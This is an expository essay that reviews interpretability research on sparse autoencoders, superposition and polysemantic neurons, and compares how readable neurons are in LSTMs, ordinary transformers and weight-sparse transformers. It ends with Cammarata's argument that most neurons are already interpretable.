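Each entry of f is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of f's entries, which keeps most of them at zero.

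In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 in detail. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the transformer's training tokens. Arabic accounts for 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of those on which its activation is above 5. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic.

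Examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed this Arabic feature. Its direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Only one neuron in the layer had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most, and only one of those 20 was Arabic.

To see whether such features were typical, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using samples from the whole range of activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median for feature samples was 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally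 provides.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had a language model describe each learned feature and then predict its activations from the description, and scored the feature by how well the predictions matched. SAE features scored better on average than single coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two older methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). This advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE offered little improvement.

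Outperforming single coordinates in the residual stream proves little about neurons, since the residual stream has no privileged basis. The comparison with ICA is more informative because ICA finds at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so it should do badly if the important features greatly outnumber the dimensions.

### What went wrong with SAE features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined SAEs after other groups had applied them to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet and researchers had found many defects in the method.

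Bricken and colleagues had already described feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues think the larger dictionaries come closer to an ideal set of fine-grained features. On this view, splitting is harmless, and a small dictionary summarizes a large one.

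But splitting makes it hard to say how many features there are, and the superposition argument depends on that number. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Suppose a model distinguishes 100 words in 100 contexts. Counting every combination as a feature gives 10,000, far too many for 512 neurons. Counting words and contexts separately gives 200, few enough for each to have its own neuron. A large enough SAE may learn a feature for each combination even if the network represents words and contexts separately.

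A related defect is absorption. An SAE might have a feature for words that begin with L that doesn't activate on "lion", because a separate feature for "lion" already represents that information. Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. The general feature then seems easy to interpret but has arbitrary exceptions. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured the problem in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, so using a larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem.

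SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. In the dictionary Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, omitting this part removed 21 per cent of the layer's contribution to prediction. The loss fell to 5.5 per cent with 131,072 features, but that is 256 features per neuron. The fully trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues left about 15 per cent of the variance unexplained in residual-stream activations from Gemma-2-2B.

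Even the part of the activations that SAEs explain may be broken down into the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and set both numbers correctly in the SAEs. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

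They then trained SAEs on real activations with some components fixed at random values or kept close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's knowledge. One of the restricted versions is less random than it appears, because each direction could move as long as its cosine with the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction within that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction the SAE needs, so this version could learn a great deal. Even so, the scores separate good SAEs from poor ones far less than their users had assumed.

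SAEs are also unstable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30 per cent of features recur when someone retrains the same SAE from a different random start. Bricken and colleagues found more agreement between two separately trained transformers, with a median correlation of 0.72 between each feature and its closest match. Such a correlation is a looser standard than finding the same feature again, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

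None of this refutes superposition. Korznikov and colleagues built superposition into their artificial data, and three of the four SAE designs still missed most of the features. An SAE's failure or high score on a real model is therefore only weak evidence about whether the model uses superposition. These criticisms don't undermine the Arabic feature, because Bricken and colleagues checked separately what activates it and what it does. It shows that a network can have a meaningful direction that isn't a neuron. Evidence for superposition would also have to show that such directions outnumber the neurons.

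### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about what a neuron responds to, while superposition is a hypothesis about how many directions a layer uses. Elhage and colleagues define a linear representation as being in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, which is always the case when features outnumber dimensions. They treat whether the features line up with neurons as a separate property. Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition, though people often infer superposition from them.

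Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition by making activations sparser and sparser, until only one neuron could be active at a time. Superposition is impossible in such a model because there are no combinations of neurons, yet individual neurons still didn't have single, clear meanings.

They explain this with a single on–off neuron and four features that are equally common, never occur together, and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. This result depends on the loss that language models train on, which rewards accurate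 probabilities. Most of the toy-model results use squared error, which need not favour shared neurons in this way.

A layer can also have fewer features than neurons but represent them in directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, two features could lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in a gated layer, where activations can be negative. These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but each neuron responds to both. The nonlinearity discourages this arrangement, but only weakly when the features are rare, because it may cause errors only when both are present.

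Mixed neurons are even useful for some calculations. The product of two quantities is xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²], and a ReLU layer can approximate the two squares with neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find that every neuron responded to both, although the problem has only two dimensions. Arguably, the sum and the difference are the real features here. This kind of mixing is also much more plausible for related quantities than for a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests.

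If features were only rotated, a method that finds at most as many directions as there are dimensions, such as ICA, could recover them all. Cunningham and colleagues found that ICA did much worse than the SAE in early layers but about as well in layer 4, which suggests that rotation might account for more in some layers than in others. The smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had 512 features for 512 neurons and already included features for French, German, base64 and text in capitals, so finding these cleaner units didn't require more features than neurons. The case for superposition rests on the features that larger dictionaries add, but splitting also makes features hardest to count in those dictionaries.

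A third possibility is that the network uses a nonlinear code, in which a feature isn't a direction. For example, a neuron might represent one feature at activations near 1 and another near 3. Cunningham and colleagues describe a coordinate of the residual stream that behaves roughly like this, but a mixture of linear features could look the same. The success of linear probes is evidence against a large role for nonlinear codes. So is a demonstration by Klindt and colleagues that an image network's activations for an elephant and for a pink ball add up to approximately its activations for a picture of both. This supports Smolensky's kind of superposition, but perpendicular features would add up just as well. Klindt and colleagues think it most likely, but don't claim to have shown, that the world contains more features than a network has dimensions.

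Finally, a network might distinguish inputs without having features in any useful sense. Ten on–off neurons can give each of 1,024 memorised phrases its own code, with every neuron on for half of them. Each neuron would look highly polysemantic, and no direction would correspond to a concept that the phrases share. Such constructions appear in proofs about what networks can compute, but they often need weights so extreme that training is unlikely to produce them. The Arabic feature is also evidence that at least some of a transformer's representation doesn't work this way. But a smaller amount of such memorisation would be hard to distinguish from superposition with current methods.

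None of these alternatives has strong evidence from large language models. It would be surprising if superposition played no part in these models, given how much rare information they store.

### Does superposition predict a difference between LSTMs and transformers?

On a simple reading, superposition predicts the opposite of what researchers reported. Language contains the same features whichever network processes it, and a small network has fewer neurons to represent them. Llama-3-8B has over a hundred times as many neurons as the LSTM with the sentiment neuron, so if both had to represent the same features, the LSTM's neurons should be more polysemantic.

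A small network probably doesn't represent the same features as a large one. When Elhage and colleagues doubled the number of dimensions in their toy model, which had far more features available than it could hold, it learned twice as many, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. This suggests that a larger network would use its extra neurons to represent rarer features, and that its neurons would be no more or less mixed than a small network's. So the toy model gives no reason to expect small LSTMs to be more readable than large transformers.

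The hypothesis does better at explaining which LSTM neurons people found. In the toy model, features get their own dimension when they are common and important. Nearly every product review is favourable or unfavourable, and the difference affects much of the wording. Grammatical number matters in almost every English sentence, and indentation matters on almost every line of code. These concepts should therefore get their own neurons even in a network that stores most other features in superposition, which fits the finding that most units in the same LSTMs had no clear meaning.

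Under superposition, the training data could produce a difference between models, since sentiment matters much less often in a broad sample of the internet than in product reviews. But the same would apply to an LSTM trained on internet text, and a transformer trained only on product reviews should develop a sentiment neuron. Superposition can therefore account for polysemantic neurons in both kinds of network. If transformers are harder to interpret, the cause must be something that differs between the studies, such as the training data, the architecture or how researchers chose their neurons.

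## Differences in architecture and in the units examined

An LSTM cell stores information, whereas an MLP neuron in a transformer computes an intermediate result at one token. Researchers comparing the two might have found a much smaller difference between LSTMs and transformers if they had looked for each concept where each network stores it.

### Inside a quotation

Karpathy and colleagues plotted their quotation cell on a quotation of 230 characters. After an LSTM reads the opening mark of such a quotation, the mark can affect later predictions only through the cell state and the hidden state. A single cell can preserve the information if its forget gate stays very close to 1.

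An LSTM could spread this information over several cells, but its gates make that awkward. Suppose a is 1 inside a quotation and b is 1 during a capitalised word. In a distributed code, cell 1 might hold a + b and cell 2 might hold a − b. During a capitalised word in a quotation, the cells hold 2 and 0. When the word ends, b returns to 0, so both cells should hold 1. A forget gate of 0.5 turns the 2 into 1, but no forget gate can turn 0 into 1. The network would have to write the missing 1 through the input gate, which requires first detecting from the hidden state that the quotation is still open. If a and b have separate cells, the update needs only a forget gate near 1 for a and one near 0 for b.

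Because an LSTM's gates act on each cell separately, they should favour storing facts with different lifetimes in different cells. This is an inference from the update equation, not an experimental result. Radford and colleagues suggested something similar for the sentiment neuron but didn't test it. The number units described by Lakretz and colleagues fit it well, because the units' gates protect a stored value until the verb. But facts that begin and end together could share cells with little disadvantage, and storing a fact in its own cell helps little if the fact matters for only three characters. Gates also can't be the whole explanation, since every cell in Karpathy's networks had them and he thought he could interpret about 5 per cent of the cells.

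A transformer doesn't have to store the opening mark in this way, because attention gives every later position direct access to it. An attention head scores how well each earlier position matches the current one, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by the total to get the weights. If the opening mark scores 8 and the other 229 positions score 0, the mark's weight is e⁸/(e⁸ + 229), or 0.93. The head then copies most of the information at the mark to the current position. No MLP neuron has to be on at the characters in between, so a search for a neuron that stays on throughout a quotation might find none, even in a transformer that closes every quotation correctly.

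Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced how a small transformer closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. They had trained the model on Python code with nearly all its weights forced to zero. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for both types of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to later tokens, including the end of the string.

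The parallel with Karpathy's cell is loose because this task is easier. A string was always open, and the model only had to choose between two ways of closing it. The opening mark also formed a single token with the parenthesis before it, so it looked different from a closing mark. In ordinary prose, opening and closing marks can be the same character, and a transformer then has to work out whether the latest one opened or closed a quotation. It may well have an "inside a quotation" neuron for this purpose, or because people write dialogue differently from narration. The equations show only that it doesn't need to keep such a neuron active to remember the mark.

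Some evidence suggests that ordinary transformers represent the type of quotation mark in a similar place. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with learned linear maps to translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double mark to the signal for a single mark, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the quotation with a single mark rose steeply. They describe these results as preliminary.

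Nesting depth, which Karpathy and colleagues also found represented in a cell, gives a clearer contrast. In another sparse model, a signal switches on at every opening bracket, and an attention head averages it over all the preceding text. One coordinate of the residual stream holds this average, which serves as the measure of depth. A second head converts it into a yes-or-no signal for nested lists. The main path contains no MLP neurons, though 48 MLP neurons omitted from the simplified account also contribute.

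Unlike a count, an average of open brackets falls as a list gets longer, even if the nesting depth stays the same. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 50 tokens give 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 given by one bracket in 10. A long nested list should therefore look like a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that their model often failed to close long nested lists correctly, and that ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake. This suggests that ordinary transformers also estimate depth by averaging, although a different mechanism might fail on long lists too. An LSTM cell that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket wouldn't have this weakness.

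### Which vectors have a privileged basis

The rotation argument from the first section can be applied to each vector in both designs. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) classifies MLP activations as privileged and the residual stream and attention vectors as not privileged. The entry for the LSTM follows from its equations.

| Vector | Operation on single coordinates | Use of the information |
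|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell state | Gates and tanh | Carried to the next step |
| Transformer residual stream | None | Passed to later layers and, through attention, to later tokens |
| Attention head values | None | Copied from earlier tokens |
| Transformer MLP activations | Nonlinearity | Used once, at one token |

In an LSTM, the vector that stores information has a privileged basis. In a transformer, the vectors that carry information from earlier text have no privileged basis, and the vector that does have one does not carry information forward. There is therefore the least reason to expect individual meaning from the coordinates of the residual stream, which Sajjad and colleagues count as neurons.

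This can't explain every disappointing result, since Bricken and colleagues examined MLP activations and still found the typical neuron unreadable.

### A summary of the surrounding text

Transformers can also have neurons that track a lasting property of a text. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson worked out how first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small get the information. Six of the attention heads in that layer spread their weights over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on which tokens it contains. The total by which each head divides its scores is then fairly stable from text to text, and Gibson replaced it with the value from one sample text. With the current token held fixed, the combined input from the six heads to neuron j becomes approximately

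inputⱼ ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ Cⱼ(xᵢ)

where pᵢ depends only on the position of token i and Cⱼ(xᵢ) mainly on which token it is. For the neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, "whilst", "colour" and "NHS" have large positive values of C, while "gotten", "color" and "GOP" have large negative ones. The neuron therefore receives a running tally of evidence about the dialect.

Because C can be computed from the model's weights, Gibson could look for such neurons without recording activations on a large corpus. A threshold on the size of C picked out at least 100 neurons, most of them for topics such as astronomy, religion or computer code. On 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between the approximate and the true input from the six heads was 0.95. The approximation was less accurate on texts with an unusual proportion of common function words, such as the Bible, where it consistently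 underestimated the input to a religion neuron.

These neurons could be harder to recognise than LSTM cells that track the same property. Gibson used the word "the" at every tested position to hold the current token's effect constant. In normal text, an MLP neuron responds to the current token as well as the context, so its activation may jump from word to word even in a passage that is British throughout. An LSTM cell with closed input gates would stay level. The neuron could therefore look much messier in a coloured passage, even if it carried the same information. This too is an inference, as Gibson didn't compare the two.

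An average over tokens works for concepts such as dialect and topic, where word order hardly matters, but it isn't enough on its own to determine whether the latest quotation mark opened or closed a quotation. Gibson's list doesn't show what share of the layer is readable, because the language model that labelled the neurons was instructed to leave out incoherent and offensive ones.

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B

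*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, gave the usual reason for not tracing a model's behaviour through its neurons, which is that interpretable features are typically combinations of very many neurons. A circuit, the set of units that accounts for a behaviour, therefore becomes too large to analyse. Arora and colleagues thought that part of the problem was the choice of units, since earlier comparisons with SAEs had used MLP outputs instead of MLP activations. They compared outputs and activations in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B.

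Their task was agreement between subject and verb, in four sentence templates. For each template they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. One member of a pair might be "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have", and the other the same phrase with "secretary", which calls for "has". The measure of behaviour, m, is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Each unit v gets an attribution score, averaged over the pairs:

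attribution = (v on the original − v on the altered sentence) × ∂m/∂v

If a neuron's activation is 3 for "secretaries" and 1 for "secretary", and each unit of activation raises m by 0.2, its attribution is 0.4. The first method they tried, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over ten points between the two activations. They then kept the k units with the highest scores, set the others to their average values and calculated

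faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m with all units − m with no units)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit is enough to reproduce the model's preference. The reverse test removed the circuit and kept everything else. It gives a measure called completeness, whose ideal value is 0.

Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains this. An MLP layer in this model also has 3.5 times as many activations as outputs, and finer units could make circuits smaller, but hardly 100 times smaller. The attribution scores of activations varied more and had more extreme values, so a few top neurons accounted for more of the total.

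Circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller. A second attribution method, RelP, closed this gap. It computes derivatives as if the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each MLP gate were constants, and it needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP uses this linear version of the model only to choose the neurons, and the tests use the original model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B too, MLP activations performed far better than MLP outputs and about as well as SAE features.

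The count of 200 treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so there may be fewer than 200 distinct neurons. It also leaves out attention, which ran normally when the tested units were MLP neurons. Some of the computation that connects the verb with its subject therefore happens outside the circuit.

### Why a small circuit can have neurons with several meanings

The experiment measures how much each neuron contributes to one choice, on four kinds of sentence, but not what else activates the neuron. If Llama-3.1-8B had 100,000 separate behaviours, each depending on 200 of its 458,752 MLP neurons, every circuit would be tiny, but the average neuron would still belong to about 44 of them. Those 44 circuits might share a theme or be unrelated, and it would be impossible to tell which from their size.

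The neurons in the agreement circuit have mixed descriptions. One neuron in layer 19 is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". A layer-30 neuron is positive on English "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Interpreting positive and negative activations separately gives clearer descriptions of these two neurons, but not of all the neurons in the circuit. Arora and colleagues found that the most important neurons involved number, tense and agreement, while the automatic descriptions of others mention chemical production, the word "Times" and railway stations. Those descriptions may be wrong, or agreement may be one of several functions these neurons serve.

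A second experiment shows how a neuron's role in a circuit can differ from its general meaning. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced this answer to 257 neurons and sorted 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". One neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Both make sense as parts of the circuit, although the first is not an Austin detector in general.

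They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but the group for the general idea of a state did not. A single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that individual neurons can matter in a large transformer, but weaker evidence about typical neurons, because the researchers selected 257 neurons by their effect on one answer and then 23 of those by their descriptions.

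### Transformers designed to have readable neurons

If architecture affects how readable neurons are, changing it should change the share that people can read. Elhage and colleagues tried this in 2022 by replacing the usual nonlinearity in the MLP layer with a softmax linear unit (SoLU):

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, so a large value reduces the shares of the others. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature on one neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it.

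In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35 to 60 per cent, with a smaller gain in the largest models. Even at 35 per cent, ordinary transformers already had many neurons with an apparent meaning. But a quick hypothesis is a lenient criterion, and a neuron that meets it may still have other roles.

SoLU on its own made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it removed this loss, but the step rescales the whole vector, so it can enlarge a distributed feature that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activations before this step, where distributed features are small and easy to overlook. They concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read and may hide others. The increase to 60 per cent therefore partly results from where they measured.

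Gao's sparse transformers restrict the weights instead. After every training step, the procedure sets all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. It also limits nonzero activations to about one in four. This sparsity gives even the residual stream something like a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would require compensating changes to the weights that would fill in most of the zeros. A neuron that can read only a few coordinates also works best if each one carries useful information by itself.

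Across 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same prediction loss. Ablating everything outside a circuit left performance on its task intact, while ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. Gao and colleagues could describe three circuits in detail, after about a day's work on each, but they had chosen them because they seemed simple. Even in the quotation circuit, only some units responded to a single thing across the training data. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other roles.

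These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If ordinary training could produce equally interpretable neurons with no loss of ability, the restrictions shouldn't require so much extra computation. Superposition predicts a need for extra computation, but more mundane causes could also explain it, such as hardware that handles scattered zeros badly and training that leaves many neurons dead.

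In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) make a more controlled comparison between two small transformers with the same architecture, trained on the same collection of simple stories. One was sparse, with about 98 per cent of its weights forced to zero, and the other was dense. They ablated single weights in the MLP layers and had a language model write a rule for when each weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent, and the rule covered no more than half of the text. On fresh text, 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse model had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5 per cent in the dense model.

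This comparison isolates the effect of sparsity on weights rather than neurons. Single weights in the dense model rarely had much effect on its predictions, and reliable rules for tiny effects are hard to find. This may partly explain the dense model's low figure, so the figure doesn't show that its neurons are less readable to the same degree.

### What else changed

The LSTM with the sentiment neuron and a recent transformer differ in much more than their architecture.

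| | Sentiment LSTM (2017) | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,096 cells | 458,752 MLP neurons |
| Depth | 1 layer | 32 layers |
| Training text | Amazon product reviews | Web text, code and other material in many languages |
| Input | One byte at a time | Tokens, often whole words |
| Access to earlier text | Cell state and hidden state | Attention |

A character model has to retain the same fact over more steps than a token model, since a quotation of 230 characters is perhaps 50 tokens long. A token can also already contain information that a character model would have to work out, as with the opening mark and parenthesis in Gao's model. However, the LSTM with the number units was trained on whole words from Wikipedia, so dedicated units don't require character input or a narrow collection of text.

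Depth affects what a typical neuron does. In the SoLU models, Elhage and colleagues found that early neurons often combined tokens into words, middle ones represented more abstract features, and late ones helped turn those features back into tokens. A random sample from a deep transformer will include many neurons that prepare the input or assemble the output. Such neurons may have a definite function without corresponding to a concept like sentiment. The "un" neuron in the "say Austin" group looks like one.

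Transformers have also changed since GPT-2. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLP layers may let a model represent more features while keeping its activations sparse, and that designs which send each token to only a few of many MLP blocks may encourage sparsity further. They didn't test either suggestion. If gates do make transformer neurons more readable, some results on older models will understate how readable neurons are in newer ones, regardless of how either compares with LSTMs.

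Several of these studies come close to varying one factor at a time, but only within transformers. The SoLU experiment changes the nonlinearity and adds normalisation, the two story models differ in the sparsity of their weights, and the Llama experiment changes only which numbers count as units. None of these studies trains an LSTM and a transformer on the same text and applies the same readability test to random neurons from both.

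Such an experiment would be feasible at the scale of the 2017 model. One could train an LSTM and a transformer on product reviews, byte by byte, until they predicted equally well, and then train another pair on mixed web text. If the training text is responsible for the sentiment neuron, both models trained on reviews should develop one, and neither model trained on web text should. If the LSTM's gates are responsible, its cells should be easier to interpret than the transformer's MLP neurons on both kinds of text.

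## The view that transformer neurons are mostly readable

The explanations so far assume that a typical transformer neuron responds to unrelated things. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He argues that most neurons in modern language models have a meaning a person can state, and that researchers missed it because they had poor tools, wrote poor descriptions or studied networks that had learned badly. When a neuron responds to several things, he thinks they are usually related.

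Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK, so his employer benefits if people believe that neural networks are easy to understand. But he is also arguing against his own earlier work. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper that helped convince the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and he started the OpenAI project that in 2023 could interpret very few neurons in a language model.

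### An image network, retrained

Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers built in 2014. Early interpretability researchers, including Cammarata, found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. One explanation was superposition, meaning that the layer had too few neurons to represent everything separately, so unrelated things shared the same neurons.

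Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training images the same. He now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the retrained neurons should still be mixed. He concludes that the original layer had learned badly.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. In a small version, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a large version had separate neurons for specific cars. He takes this to mean that a small network learns broader concepts instead of representing unrelated ones in the same neuron. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues predicts some mixing whenever rare features outnumber neurons, but Cammarata found hardly any at any size. The toy model doesn't clearly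 predict more mixing in smaller networks, since its smaller versions represented fewer features.

That is good evidence about InceptionV1, though Cammarata himself judged what was readable. It's weaker evidence about language models, because InceptionV1 sorts images into 1,000 categories and a language model can use far more features than that.

Cammarata also withdraws an older piece of evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, found a car feature in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of these neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

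The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found in a small language model doesn't depend on this circuit, and it is still evidence that reading neurons one at a time can miss something. But on Cammarata's account, a layer that small should have broad neurons, like the one in that layer that responds to non-English languages in general.

### Cats, cars and "do it yourself"

The most famous polysemantic neuron, unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata on how he changed his mind about it. Cammarata opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show, and saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

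According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases support the V-shape description better than the cats and cars do, because "cats or cars" gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table. They would be most convincing if Cammarata had settled on the V shape before looking at them.

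On 30 October he revised the essay. According to HeadTopics, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a more modest claim. If the neuron detected only V shapes, a cat with no V in its outline should leave it inactive. If the V shape only explains why the network grouped cats with cars, the neuron may still detect two separate things.

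Cammarata reports more than 100 other neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose common to cars, dogs and other objects. When a list of nouns makes no sense, he tries to describe the neuron without groups of nouns.

His main example from language is a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, since "diy" contains "iy" and is short for "do it yourself", but someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they had nothing in common. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. A neuron extends from the pattern it already detects to a related one, and then extends again from there. The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he worked on, but he had not then watched neurons change during training.

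Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on Base64 strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the strings, he found words with "pr", and translating the Bengali led him back to "pr" too. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters. When "p" comes first in its group of three, "pr" plus any lower-case letter becomes a group that begins with "cHJ", which a model could learn as it learns any other spelling.

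Sometimes a neuron seems unreadable because of a flaw in the tool used to interpret it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of the puzzling passages, it was active because the next word was "boat", but the software used only the preceding text to determine the context.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Recursive generalization and superposition both allow one neuron to respond to several things. Under superposition, two features can share a neuron if they seldom occur together, whether or not they are similar. The network has many almost equally good ways to pair features, so a researcher who knows one member of a pair can infer almost nothing about the other. Under recursive generalization, however, each new meaning resembles an earlier one, so the known meanings should help a researcher guess the rest.

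Many neurons are consistent with both superposition and recursive generalization. A neuron that responds to French and Spanish fits either explanation, because the languages are similar and a given token rarely belongs to both. Neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things, such as the Korean text and HTTP requests in Anthropic's example, are more informative. Superposition predicts many of these. If recursive generalization were the whole explanation, someone could find a connection in each case, as Cammarata did with "pr".

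Saved copies of a network from different stages of training allow a more direct test. If a neuron grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" by way of "diy", an early copy should respond only to "iy" and a later one to "iy" and "diy". Superposition does not require this intermediate stage. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that they were growing into "reasonable, adjacent territory". He was right to check these neurons, because they are the least favourable to his view. But "reasonable" is his own judgement, and a sceptic might see the same growth as arbitrary.

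A different approach is to look at how a neuron affects the output. An MLP neuron has only one output vector, so a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests uses the same vector for both. If the two uses are related in a way that matters for prediction, that vector helps in both cases. If not, the neuron also adds whatever is useful for HTTP requests when the text is Korean, and other neurons may have to cancel it.

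*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines these outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The questions have no topic in common, but the same word helps to answer both. Choi and colleagues' automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

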